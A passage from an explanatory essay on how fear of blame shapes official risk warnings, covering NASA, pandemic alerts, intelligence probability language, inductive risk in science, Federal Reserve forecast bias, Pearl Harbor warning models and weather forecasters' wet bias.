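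The sociologist Diane Vaughan explained the first accident differently in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Earlier flights had returned safely with damaged seals, and she argued that engineers and managers had gradually come to regard such damage as normal. On this account, NASA under-warned because it misjudged the probability of disaster, not because it punished alarm. The two explanations are compatible, since people who hear few objections more easily believe that a risk is acceptable. But both accidents are famous because the engineers' worries proved justified. They don't show how often engineers objected to launches that then went well, or whether NASA's managers were generally wrong to discount such objections.

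NASA was also judging a danger from its own project, and a warning would have meant losing a launch. Johnson (2016) argues in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* that American agencies can tolerate far more risk from their own work than from the companies they regulate. Regulators often act when there is a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person. Yet in 2000 a government laboratory started up a particle collider after assessors had used one risk model to put the chance of creating a particle that might destroy the Earth at no more than one in 10,000. Their report called the margin "comfortable," which was odd even though the figure was an upper limit, not an estimate, and the assessors later changed it to one in 100,000.

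### What voters reward

Politicians have a further reason to neglect a danger before it arrives. Healy and Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009) compared federal disaster spending with votes in 3,141 American counties in the presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief, mostly payments to people who had suffered losses. On average, they did not reward it for preparedness, such as flood protection and firefighter training. According to Malhotra's *Disaster Relief Helps the Incumbent* (2012), doubling relief payments before an election added about half a percentage point to the incumbent's share of the vote.

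Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage within a single election cycle and about $15 in total. They suggest several reasons why voters might not reward this spending. For example, nobody can see the damage that a levee prevented, and the flood may come after the president who paid for the levee has left office. Relief, by contrast, arrives as a cheque soon after a disaster that everyone has seen.

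This is only indirect evidence about warnings, because a warning costs much less than a levee and is easier to notice, and a lack of reward for preparing differs from blame for a false alarm. But the finding weakens the claim that politicians will do anything to avoid a disaster, since they can win back some votes by responding generously to one.

It also doesn't follow that voters dislike prevention. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) reports two large national surveys in which most Americans supported more spending on it, even at the expense of relief or other programmes, and favoured candidates who pursued it. Ballot measures to fund disaster prevention passed as often as other measures did, which is stronger evidence than the surveys because these were actual votes. Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters seldom hear about prevention, and they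 cite research showing that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief. If so, politicians could be neglecting dangers because they misjudge voters, much as Britain's ministers misjudged the public's reaction to the ban on beef on the bone.

### Two influenza alarms

In February 1976, a new strain of swine influenza infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one. Scientists feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. David Sencer, director of the Centers for Disease Control, recommended vaccinating the whole country, and President Ford announced the programme in March. More than 40 million Americans had received the vaccine by December, when the government suspended the programme because some of them had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare form of paralysis. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated. The pandemic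 never came, and in early 1977 the new health secretary, Joseph Califano, dismissed Sencer.

In his memo recommending the programme, Sencer followed the logic of a low threshold, arguing that the government could tolerate needless spending better than needless death and illness. But he called an epidemic a "strong possibility" without giving a probability, so it is hard to judge whether he over-warned or took a reasonable precaution that proved unnecessary. He also lost his job after a vaccination campaign that harmed people, not after a warning alone. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the affair at Califano's request, criticised officials for treating making the vaccine and giving it to everyone as a single decision. The officials could have stockpiled the vaccine and waited for the virus to spread.

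Sencer's dismissal did not stop his successors from acting when another new strain, H1N1, appeared in 2009. The United States declared a public health emergency in April, within days of identifying its first cases. It ordered ingredients for a vaccine in May and put off deciding whether to use them, as Neustadt and Fineberg might have advised. That is evidence against a lasting deterrent effect, though after 33 years few of the same officials were still in charge.

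The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an H1N1 pandemic that June, and governments bought huge quantities of vaccine. The disease proved milder than many had feared. In 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe accused health authorities, including the WHO, of wasting public money and spreading unjustified fear. The *British Medical Journal* reported that year that some of the WHO's advisers had ties to drug companies. An independent review chaired by Fineberg found no evidence of wrongdoing. The WHO took much of the blame for a supposed false alarm, although the pandemic was real. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths, but in 2012 Dawood and colleagues estimated that the virus had killed between 151,700 and 575,400 people in its first year.

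Some of the WHO's later behaviour looks like a result of the criticism of 2009. When Ebola spread through West Africa in 2014, the WHO did not declare an international emergency until August, more than four months after Guinea had confirmed the outbreak. Internal documents obtained by the Associated Press show that officials worried a declaration could anger African governments and damage their countries' economies. But officials could have had these worries without that criticism.

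France offers a more suggestive case. Its health minister, Roselyne Bachelot, ordered 94 million doses of H1N1 vaccine and was ridiculed when only about 6 million people had the injection. Over the next decade, the state's stock of protective masks fell from well over a billion to just over 100 million, and France ran short when COVID-19 arrived in 2020. Bachelot's embarrassment can explain only part of the decline, because tight budgets, expired masks and a decision to make employers keep their own supplies also contributed.

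## The case that blame makes warnings vague

Critics attacked the World Health Organization for raising an alarm in 2009 and for delaying one in 2014. Officials who expect blame for either error can try to avoid it by saying that something "could" or "may" happen.

Suppose an intelligence analyst writes, "The militia could attack the port this month." The analyst can point to the warning if the militia attacks, and can say they never predicted an attack if it doesn't. Hedging means wording a judgment this way, so that few or no outcomes could show it to be wrong.

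A single outcome can't refute a vague warning or a numerical probability. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, gives the example of a general who puts the chance of winning a battle at 70% and then loses. The general may have judged badly or just been unlucky. But given a hundred numerical forecasts, a critic can check whether the events happened about as often as predicted. A critic can't do this with a hundred forecasts that something "could" happen, because they are consistent with any number of disasters.

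### When hedging pays

A vague statement still brings some blame. After a disaster, people will ask why the warning wasn't clearer, and if nothing happens, they may complain that they worried for no reason. Suppose an official expects the following amounts of blame, in arbitrary units.

| What the official does | Disaster happens | No disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 50 | 0 |
| Says that it "could" happen | 5 | 1 |
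| Gives a plain warning | 0 | 10 |

If the only choices were warning and silence, the official would warn when the probability was above about 17%. If the official can also say "could", they do best by saying nothing below about 2%, warning plainly above about 64%, and saying "could" in between. People who hear "could" then learn only that the probability is between about 2% and 64%. If they should act at 10%, they can't tell whether the probability is that high.

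This argument depends on people being lenient about vagueness. If a vague statement before a disaster brought 30 units of blame instead of 5, the official would hedge only when the chance of disaster was between about 5% and 23%. Showing that vague language is common therefore doesn't show that blame causes it. Officials who hedge to avoid blame must at least believe that hedging protects them, and they may be wrong.

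### "A serious possibility"

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies considered whether the Soviet Union's allies would invade Yugoslavia, which had broken with Stalin. They concluded that an attack that year "should be considered a serious possibility." Sherman Kent, a historian on the CIA board responsible for the estimate, described what happened next in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964).

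A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Kent what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who had taken it to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had meant. They had all approved the same sentence, but their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. The invasion never came, and whether the estimate was a false alarm depends on which board member's odds one uses.

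Kent and a colleague, the lawyer Max Foster, drew up a chart that gave five phrases a numerical meaning. "Almost certain" meant about 93%, "probable" about 75%, and "almost certainly not" about 7%. They had started with eleven phrases but decided that such fine distinctions went beyond the evidence. They reserved "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate and banned putting adjectives such as "serious" in front of it.

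Many of Kent's colleagues laughed at the chart or ignored it. He called his more thoughtful opponents "poets" and his own side "mathematicians." The poets believed that a writer could convey only a general sense of uncertain matters, and one accused Kent of giving language a bogus precision. Kent admitted that many readers were poets too and might not notice how carefully an analyst had chosen a word. He gave up trying to get an agreed vocabulary and settled for pestering his colleagues. A survey by Wark in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, published the same year as Kent's article, found general agreement about "probable" but much disagreement about other terms.

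Kent thought that analysts wrote vaguely partly to avoid blame. When a judgment is difficult, he wrote, they look for an expression that "absolves us completely of the responsibility" or at least puts some distance between them and the estimate. They write that something "appears" to be true without saying to whom. When a customer insists on an answer to an impossible question, they offer a forecast that holds only if several conditions are met, and leave the customer to guess whether they will be.

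But the Yugoslav estimate suggests that warnings can be vague even if nobody fears blame, because vague wording lets a committee finish its work. A board member who thought an attack 20% likely and one who thought it 80% likely could both sign a sentence about a "serious possibility."

### Percentages and official bands

In January 1976, the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency began putting percentages on judgments in some of its reports. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) reports that two of the generals who led the agency in those years thought that if weather forecasters could use numbers, intelligence analysts could too. The agency surveyed 750 readers, and most of the 128 who replied liked the percentages. It then extended them to all the major judgments in one series of reports, but the practice lapsed within a few years.

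Marchio thinks the main reason was probably that the officials who had championed the percentages left. Some analysts also worried that the figures suggested more precision than the evidence justified, and one recalled that training was poor and that nobody consistently tracked whether the judgments were accurate. Marchio doesn't list fear of blame as a reason, though few officials would have recorded that motive in writing.

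The agencies returned to the problem after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. These failures led Congress to require checks on whether intelligence reports expressed uncertainty properly, according to researchers at the National Intelligence University. The current rules are in *Analytic Standards* (2015), also called ICD 203, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American agencies. When analysts express a likelihood, they must use a term from one of two lists.

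| First list | Second list | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Neither list includes "could," "may" or "possible." The rules also forbid analysts from avoiding difficult judgments "to minimize the risk of being wrong," which suggests that ODNI thought some analysts were doing this.

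The bands are a great improvement on "serious possibility," but they suit warnings badly. Suppose again that the public wants a warning at 10%. An analyst who believes the risk is 6% and one who believes it is 19% should both write "very unlikely," although only the second risk justifies a warning. Even at 40%, four times the threshold, the correct word is "unlikely," which most readers will find reassuring. Kent noticed with his own chart that a 30% chance of something important matters a great deal, but calling it "improbable" would probably sound much more negative than the writer intended. An analyst who follows the rules and isn't worried about blame can therefore still leave readers too calm.

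### Does vagueness protect anyone?

In early 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, told President Kennedy that a CIA plan to invade Cuba had "a fair chance of ultimate success." The officer who wrote the report later said the phrase was meant as a warning, and that the chiefs had put the odds of success at about three in ten. But the head of the Marine Corps thought the plan should have worked, and the plan's supporters quoted the phrase in their briefings. After the invasion collapsed at the Bay of Pigs, Kennedy complained that the chiefs "had just sat there nodding, saying it would work."

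In *War and Chance*, Friedman (2019) uses this episode to show the harm vague estimates can do. He argues from experiments and a review of supposed intelligence failures that analysts who leave their estimates vague may attract more blame, because critics can choose the interpretation that looks worst in hindsight. This is plausible, but we can't settle it from the historical record, because vague estimates that protected the analysts would have caused no scandal and left little trace. A CIA officer who reviewed the book as Charles Heard (2019) adds that policymakers remember their own history flatteringly. A president who ordered a failed invasion, for example, has reason to say that nobody warned him, whatever words his generals used.

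Experiments can hold the outcome fixed and vary only the wording of the forecast. In *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, Jenkins, Harris and Lark told 291 people about an erupting volcano and gave them a scientist's estimate of the chance that lava would travel 3.5 kilometres. Some read that this was "unlikely," some that it had a "20% likelihood," and the rest read both expressions, in either order. Participants rated how knowledgeable and trustworthy the scientist seemed, then did so again after learning that the lava had gone that far.

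The scientist lost credibility in every version, but lost least with the number alone and most with the word alone. Adding the number in brackets after the word did little to reduce the loss. In a second experiment, with 243 people and a flood or a forest fire, the scientist lost about as much credibility with a range of "10–30%" as with "20%," and less with either than with "unlikely." A third, with 246 people, found no clear difference between a single number, a wide range and a narrow one. Using a word had a modest effect, accounting for 8 or 9% of the variation in the loss of credibility, and it did not noticeably change people's decisions about evacuating or how much they would pay for insurance.

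"Unlikely" is a poor example of a hedge, because it tells people to expect that nothing will happen. These results therefore don't show that vagueness fails to protect forecasters from blame, though they are sometimes read that way. Jenkins (2018) proposed that people judge a source by whether the direction of its phrase, towards the event or away from it, matches the outcome. If so, people should judge a source that said "unlikely" harshly after a disaster, but one that said "could" much less harshly, because "could" points towards the event. Jenkins and colleagues expected "a chance" to do about as well as a number, but they did not test it.

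The same theory implies that forecasters who say "unlikely" should look good when the disaster doesn't happen. Later experiments with a stock-market forecast supported this. When the unlikely price rise did not occur, people gave the adviser more credit for saying "unlikely" than for giving a number. Someone who calls rare dangers "unlikely" will therefore usually gain a little credibility and occasionally lose a lot. Wording seems to matter less for false alarms, since an earlier experiment by the same researchers found no difference between words and numbers when a "likely" event failed to happen.

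Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic (2010), in *The Effects of Presenting Imprecise Probabilities in Intelligence Forecasts*, found some support for the idea that imprecision protects forecasters from blame. They gave people mock intelligence forecasts that stated the probability as either a single number or a range. After learning the outcome, people tended to blame the source less and consider it more credible if it had given a range. The forecasts were about terrorism instead of natural hazards, which may explain why the result differs from that of Jenkins and colleagues. A range is also an honest hedge, because someone can still check many ranges against events.

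The experiments have tested forecasters who sounded reassuring and those who gave ranges. They haven't measured how much people blame an official who said that a disaster "could" happen, which is the most important number in the table of blame above.

### What vagueness costs

Vague words would do little harm if analysts' probabilities contained no more information than the words. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested this in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, using 888,328 percentage forecasts of world events from a tournament sponsored by American intelligence agencies. They rounded the forecasts to match various sets of verbal categories, including the seven official bands, and measured how much accuracy fell.

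Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate. Forecasts close to 0 or 100%, and ones about events a few days away, accounted for only part of this. The best forecasters lost the most accuracy, because their finer distinctions more often reflected real differences in likelihood.

Making a single forecast vaguer can reduce its accuracy only slightly. A common measure of error squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a well-calibrated forecaster says 6%, the average error is about 0.056. Rounding 6% to 12.5%, the middle of the "very unlikely" band, raises the error to about 0.061, or by about 7%. But people who should act only when the probability reaches 10% would then take precautions they don't need.

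The tournament probably understates the harm of vague language in one respect, because rounding assumes that every reader knows which band a word stands for, but the readers of the Yugoslav estimate did not. It may overstate the harm in another, because its questions had clear answers and participants could learn from their results. Analysts often have to judge matters such as a leader's intentions, where nobody may ever find out who was right.

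### Caution in Canadian forecasts

Analysts who use numbers can still hedge by staying close to 50%. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, looked for this hedging in 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. The analysts discriminated very well, giving much higher probabilities to events that happened than to events that did not. They were also fairly well calibrated. Their main fault was underconfidence, since events they considered likely happened more often than they forecast and events they considered unlikely happened less often.

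Analysts were more underconfident about forecasts that mattered more to policy, as one would expect if they feared blame. They were also more underconfident about difficult questions. But few forecasts fell between 40 and 60%, the range analysts would have chosen if they only wanted to protect themselves. They seem to have been willing to commit themselves, though not quite as far as their knowledge allowed. They may have held back because they did not know how accurate they were, rather than because they feared blame.

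Underconfident analysts overstate unlikely dangers and understate likely ones. Suppose the public takes precautions when the probability of harm reaches 10%. An analyst who says 15% when the true figure is 5% will cause needless precautions, but saying 75% instead of 90% makes little difference, because the public would act on either figure. When misses do far more harm than false alarms, the threshold for acting is low, so underconfidence is more likely to cause over-warning than under-warning.

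### The defence of words

Analysts have reasons unrelated to blame for using words rather than numbers. Jenkins and colleagues cite research showing that people generally prefer to receive probabilities as numbers but to give them as words. Friedman spoke to hundreds of practitioners for his book and doubts that many of them avoid probabilities for selfish reasons. He thinks it is mostly pundits and people at the highest levels of government who do so.

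Intelligence estimates are also less evasive than the theory suggests. *Verbal probability expressions in national intelligence estimates* (Kesselman, 2008) counted uses of 50 probability words in the main conclusions of American estimates since the 1950s. "Will" was by far the most common, with more than 700 uses. Some of those may have appeared beside "probably," but such frequent use is surprising if analysts avoid committing themselves.

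Some of the worst failures came from estimates that were too definite. In 1983, a panel set up by the director of the CIA studied the judgments that had preceded major surprises. *The Limits of Prediction* (Bobby W., 2019) recounts that the panel blamed the most serious errors on forecasts of a single outcome, which reflected a prejudice that things would go on as before. A few vague sentences about other outcomes might have improved those estimates.

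Sometimes nobody can give useful odds. In a note that American agencies began including in their estimates in the 2000s, reproduced by Marchio, "might" refers to situations whose likelihood analysts cannot assess, usually because they lack information. Used this way, the word is informative, but readers can't easily tell whether an analyst lacked evidence or was afraid to commit to odds. Bobby W. recommends describing several ways a situation could develop, along with their relative probabilities and the signs that would point to each. Without those, he warns, a list of scenarios only adds to the confusion.

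Defenders of words also worry, with some basis, that a percentage makes a guess look like a measurement. In Friedman's 2025 study, nearly 2,000 national security officials put numbers on their judgments and were heavily overconfident, although brief training helped. But overconfident officials will be just as wrong when they write "almost certainly," and their errors will be harder to notice.

Readers can misunderstand numbers as well. In 2011, President Obama asked his advisers how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, by Friedman and Zeckhauser, reports that their answers ranged from 30 or 40% to 95%, and that Obama found the discussion confusing. He treated the chance as fifty-fifty, although Heard notes that the estimates together pointed to about two-thirds. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue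 that advisers can always combine such a range into a single, clearer figure. Verbal estimates might have confused the president less, but only by hiding the advisers' disagreement, as "serious possibility" did in 1951.

The evidence on how readers use numbers is mixed. In *Communicating Risk in Intelligence Forecasts*, Dieckmann (2007) gave people simulated reports about terrorist attacks. Participants found the reports more useful with numbers, but the written account of the evidence influenced their sense of the danger more than the stated probability did. People who were better with numbers relied on the probability more. In Friedman's experiments with more than 600 national security professionals, small differences in probability changed participants' decisions, even though many insisted that such differences wouldn't. More explicit probabilities also made them more cautious about risking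 lives.

Many analysts remain unconvinced. A writer in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, who has written and edited thousands of assessments, reports that only a tiny percentage used the official framework. The writer complains that it asks analysts to judge probabilities to within five percentage points when they can give only a general range, but only the highest and lowest bands are that narrow. The writer prefers plain words such as "unlikely" and says it means less than 30% of the time, but in the official table it can mean up to 45%.

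## The case that a lean toward warning serves the public

Someone has to decide how much evidence is enough to raise an alarm. An official who orders an evacuation when the chance of a flood is only 5% may fear an inquiry. But she may also have judged that a missed flood would do 30 times as much harm as a needless evacuation, in which case the public should want her to give the same order. Defenders of a lean toward warning think critics often mistake a sensible response to unequal harms for self-protection.

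### How sure a scientist needs to be

The philosopher Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists can't avoid weighing harms in this way. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. The worse a mistake would be, the stronger the evidence should be. We should demand far more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner wondered how sure the builders of the first atomic bomb had needed to be that it wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had asked themselves.

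Philosophers use Carl Hempel's term "inductive risk" for the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Rudner applies the logic of the warning threshold to scientific conclusions. If he is right, a toxicologist who calls a chemical dangerous on modest evidence isn't necessarily being timid or unscientific.

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, extended the argument to decisions that scientists make long before they reach a conclusion. Her main example is a study published in 1978, in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical fed rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years. Regulators relied heavily on the study's count of liver tumours in the female rats. Pathologists re-examined the liver slides for the Environmental Protection Agency in 1980 and for the paper industry in 1990, and the count changed each time. The seven pathologists in the 1990 review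 could not agree on how to classify some of the growths, so they voted.

A pathologist who calls every borderline growth cancerous could prompt needless regulation, while calling them all harmless could endanger the public. Better evidence would reduce both risks, but a study of 200 rats cost about $3 million. With only 50 rats at each dose, researchers could not detect a chemical that gave cancer to one extra rat in a hundred. Douglas concludes that scientists in this position have to consider which error would be worse.

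She doesn't think pathologists are entitled to see a tumour because they want to see one. The harm from an error can affect how much evidence a scientist demands, but it is not itself evidence. But this distinction is hard to enforce. The 1990 count led Maine to relax its regulations, which suited the industry that had paid for the review. The pathologists may have been entirely honest, but scientists can use the same discretion to protect the public, a sponsor or a reputation, and nobody can tell which from the slides.

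### Can scientists leave the decision to others?

In 1956, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report how probable each one is. Parents who have a child vaccinated against polio can act on a high probability that the vaccine is safe, although people often describe them as accepting its safety as certain. A probability is also useful to people with different things at stake. A doctor vaccinating healthy children needs to be surer that a batch is safe than a researcher about to test it on animals.

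Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5%, and must have decided that the evidence for it was good enough. This is true, but it supports only a weak version of his argument, because reporting 5% when the evidence supports 6% will change few decisions, while wrongly declaring a drug safe could kill people.

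*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) suggests that scientists who can't give a precise probability can state their uncertainty openly and weaken their claims until no reasonable person would doubt them. If they can't agree on a range, for example, they can give an order of magnitude. Betz's model is the IPCC, the United Nations climate panel, which gives its authors this guidance.

But a claim can be too weak to be useful. A forecast that the sea will rise by 0 to 5 metres is very likely to be right, but an engineer can't use it to decide how high to build a sea wall. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, argue that no formal method can settle such trade-offs. The IPCC's 2007 sea-level range, which left out any acceleration in ice flow, was scientifically defensible, but a planner who overlooked that caveat would have prepared for too small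 a rise. A reply to Betz, *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, similarly argues that the panel still has to "translate" its claims.

Douglas answers that reporting a probability comes too late. By the time a minister hears that a chemical carries a certain risk, someone has already classified the borderline slides, and the minister can't correct for a choice that nobody has mentioned. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, adds that advisers have to make value judgments for practical reasons, partly because public decisions differ from private ones. A flood siren, for example, is either on or off and everyone in the valley hears it, so somebody has to choose one threshold for all of them.

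These answers show that values can't be removed from warnings entirely, but they don't make Jeffrey's advice bad. A scientist who can give a probability usually should, and she can describe the borderline judgments behind it. The argument from inductive risk concerns the harm an error would do to other people, so it gives a scientist no reason to consider her own embarrassment.

### The Federal Reserve's inflation forecasts

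If forecasters lean toward warning because misses do a lot of harm, they should lean less that way, or lean against warning, when they think misses do little. Forecasts by the staff of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, may be an example. The staff forecast inflation before each meeting of the committee that sets interest rates. A high forecast serves as a warning, because higher rates take time to bring inflation down.

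Capistrán (2008), in *Bias in Federal Reserve inflation forecasts*, found that the Fed's staff tended to forecast too little inflation from late 1968 until Paul Volcker became chairman in August 1979, and too much from then until mid-1998. Volcker and his successor, Alan Greenspan, were known for being more determined to keep inflation low than earlier chairmen. The 2005 working paper behind the article, published under the name Capistrán Carmona, gives these estimates of the bias in percentage points. A positive number means inflation tended to be higher than forecast.

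| Forecast for | Up to 1974 | 1975 to mid-1979 | Mid-1979 to mid-1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current quarter | +0.34 | −0.29 | −0.31 |
| One quarter ahead | +0.72 | −0.05 | −0.53 |
| Two quarters ahead | +0.68 | +0.42 | −0.45 |
| Three quarters ahead | – | +0.43 | −0.52 |
| Four quarters ahead | – | +0.89 | −0.56 |

All the estimates for the last period are clearly different from zero. Most of the earlier estimates are not, and each is based on 25 or fewer quarters of data.

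Such a bias could arise when errors in one direction do more harm than errors in the other. Suppose that inflation is equally likely to be 2% or 4%, and that the harm from an error grows with its square. A forecaster who considers both directions equally bad should say 3%. If forecasting too low does four times as much harm as forecasting too high by the same amount, the best forecast is 3.6%. That forecast will be too high on average, but its errors will do less harm on average than those of a 3% forecast.

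The ratio Capistrán estimated for the years after 1979 is also four. For the earlier years it was about one third, so the staff behaved as if forecasting too much inflation were three times as bad as forecasting too little.

However, Capistrán inferred these costs from the bias itself, by finding the ratio that would make the forecasts sensible, and almost any steady bias would yield some ratio. A partial check was whether the same ratio could explain both the errors at several horizons and why the staff seemed to ignore useful information in private forecasts. The ratio for the period after 1979 passed this test. The estimate for the earlier period is much less reliable because it used only 41 observations.

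The staff may also have been slow to notice changes in inflation, which rose for much of the earlier period and fell for much of the later one. Or they may have misjudged how low unemployment could go before it pushed up prices. Capistrán thinks mistakes like these can't explain a bias that lasted almost 20 years, because the staff could have corrected it by looking at their past errors.

If the Federal Reserve's staff leaned toward warning because they treated a miss as worse than a false alarm, political blame probably wasn't why they treated it that way. Alan Blinder, a former vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve, wrote that a central bank takes "far more political heat" for raising interest rates to prevent inflation than for cutting them to prevent unemployment. Yet after 1979 the staff leaned toward warning of inflation. This supports the idea that people sometimes lean toward warning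 because they think a miss would be worse, although the staff may have cared more about their chairman's opinion than about politicians'. The staff's lean doesn't show that a ratio of four was right for the public. In Capistrán's model, a central bank that leans this way keeps interest rates higher than it otherwise would, which may hurt people looking for work.

### An analyst who adopts someone else's costs

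Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, worked out how an intelligence analyst should warn if only the decision maker's losses counted. In their model, the analyst updates the probability of an attack as signals arrive. Each time, she compares the expected loss from an alert with that from waiting to learn more, allowing for how long the response would take.

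Blum and Paté-Cornell illustrated the model with the weeks before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, on Oahu, Hawaii, on December 7, 1941. From November 27, American listening stations heard nothing from Japan's aircraft carriers, and naval intelligence concluded that the carriers were in home waters. In the model, the silence counts as evidence of where the carriers were, because a fleet heading for Oahu would probably keep quiet, while one near some other places would probably use its radios. Each silent day therefore made an attack on Oahu slightly more likely, though an attack on Manila Bay in the Philippines remained much more likely.

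By Blum and Paté-Cornell's calculation, the analyst should have warned on December 2 of an attack on Oahu, though the probability was tiny. Even on December 6, their model put the chance of an attack within a week at only 2.5%. They had assumed that a surprise attack on Oahu would cost 100,000 times as much as an alert, so an alert was worthwhile at any probability above about 0.001%. They admit that only their own "sense of history" supports these costs, so the example doesn't show that the Navy's analysts should have warned. It does show that an analyst with a low threshold can still wait for more information. Here the analyst could wait several days, because the carriers needed at least four and a half days to reach Oahu and the Americans needed two to prepare.

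The model assumes that the analyst "has adopted the principal's costs," the principal being the decision maker she serves. Blum and Paté-Cornell deliberately left out cases in which the two want different things, because they were describing how analysts should behave. Personal blame creates such cases. Suppose an analyst expects 50 times as much blame for missing the attack as for sending the fleet to sea unnecessarily. Even then, she would warn only if the chance of an attack were at least about 2%. On December 5, the last day that would have left two days to prepare, the model put the chance of an attack on Oahu within four days at 0.5%. She would not have warned, although the admirals in the example would have wanted a warning days earlier.

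### Why a low threshold doesn't justify a high number

The argument for leaning toward warning justifies acting on a small probability of danger, but not overstating that probability. An AI company acts on a small probability when it gives a model a stricter safety rating because it hasn't ruled out a danger.

Suppose the true chance of a flood is 5%, but forecasters put it at 20%. Two shopkeepers would each lose $100,000 in a flood. One can protect her shop for $3,000, or 3% of the loss. She should do so at either probability, so the exaggeration doesn't affect her decision. The other would have to pay $10,000, or 10% of the loss. He should take the risk at 5%, but the forecast leads him to spend $10,000 to avoid an expected loss of $5,000.

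The exaggeration can't help anybody who believes the number and weighs the costs correctly. It changes the decisions only of people whose protection costs between 5% and 20% of their potential loss, and all of them would do better to take the risk. The higher number may help complacent people, possibly many, who won't protect themselves unless the number is alarming, but it harms people who take forecasts seriously. The forecaster could instead say that the chance is 5% and advise most people to act at 5%. A shopkeeper with expensive flood barriers could then ignore that advice.

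This objection applied less to the Federal Reserve's forecasts when the bank used them itself, because the staff could fit them to the bank's own view of how bad each kind of error would be. Capistrán notes that forecasters should give the probabilities of all possible outcomes if their users disagree about which errors are worse, or if the forecasters don't know what their users think.

### Do listeners discount exaggerated forecasts?

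A defender of exaggeration could also argue that it does no harm because people correct for it. If everyone knows that a forecaster multiplies small risks by four, they will take "20%" to mean 5%, and the second shopkeeper will keep his money.

The Federal Reserve's record suggests that learning to correct for a forecaster's bias is difficult even for experts. The economists Christina and David Romer studied its staff's inflation forecasts up to 1991 and found no bias overall, because the underestimates before 1979 roughly cancelled out the later overestimates. In the late 1970s, inflation tended to be about 0.9 points higher than the staff had forecast four quarters earlier. A reader who learned to add 0.9 points would have been almost 1.5 points too high on average after 1979, when the unadjusted forecasts were too high by less than 0.6 points.

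This is only indirect evidence about ordinary listeners. The Federal Reserve kept each forecast secret for about five years, so outsiders could not learn its habits as they went along. People who see a forecast every day and soon find out whether it was right may learn the forecaster's habits much better.

But discounting causes problems even when listeners do it well. If people get used to dividing every warning by four, they will take an honest forecaster's 20% to mean 5%. The second shopkeeper will then save $10,000 on flood barriers and face an expected loss of $20,000. The forecaster can avoid this only by exaggerating too, or by persuading people that she doesn't exaggerate.

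Discounting also works only if the exaggeration follows a rule that listeners can reverse. If a forecaster always multiplies the risk by four, listeners can divide by four to recover the true figure, at least for small risks. But if the forecaster says "20%" for any chance from 5% to 20%, the shopkeeper can't tell whether the risk is above 10%, which is what he needs to know, however well he understands the forecaster's motives.

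## Do commercial rain forecasts exaggerate because of blame?

Exaggeration is easier to detect in rain forecasts than in most warnings, because the forecasts state a probability and anyone can check them within days. The best-known claim that blame distorts forecasts is also about rain. In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), the statistician Nate Silver reported that commercial forecasters in the United States had a wet bias, meaning that it rained less often than their stated probabilities implied.

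Silver drew on records kept by Eric Floehr, whose company ForecastWatch compares forecasts with the actual weather. Forecasts from the National Weather Service, a government agency, were well calibrated. When The Weather Channel, a commercial broadcaster and website, gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained only about 5% of the time, though its 70% forecasts were accurate. Local television stations exaggerated the chance of rain even more.

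Silver attributed this to blame. In *The weatherman is not a moron* (2012), a magazine version of the argument, he wrote that people don't mind an unexpectedly nice day but curse the forecaster when unexpected rain ruins a picnic. Viewers may also treat a 5% chance of rain as no chance at all, and feel misled if they get wet. Bruce Rose, a former vice president of The Weather Channel, told Silver that the company would probably be in trouble if its forecasts had "zero bias in precipitation."

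Companies seldom admit to a bias, so Rose's remark deserves some weight. But it explains why the company could tolerate forecasts that were too wet, not how they became that way. If the bias had arisen by accident, the company would have had little reason to correct it as long as viewers didn't complain. Silver's premise about viewers is plausible, since the Germans who graded wrong forecasts marked misses more harshly than false alarms, but the difference was small.

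### The Weather Channel's low probabilities

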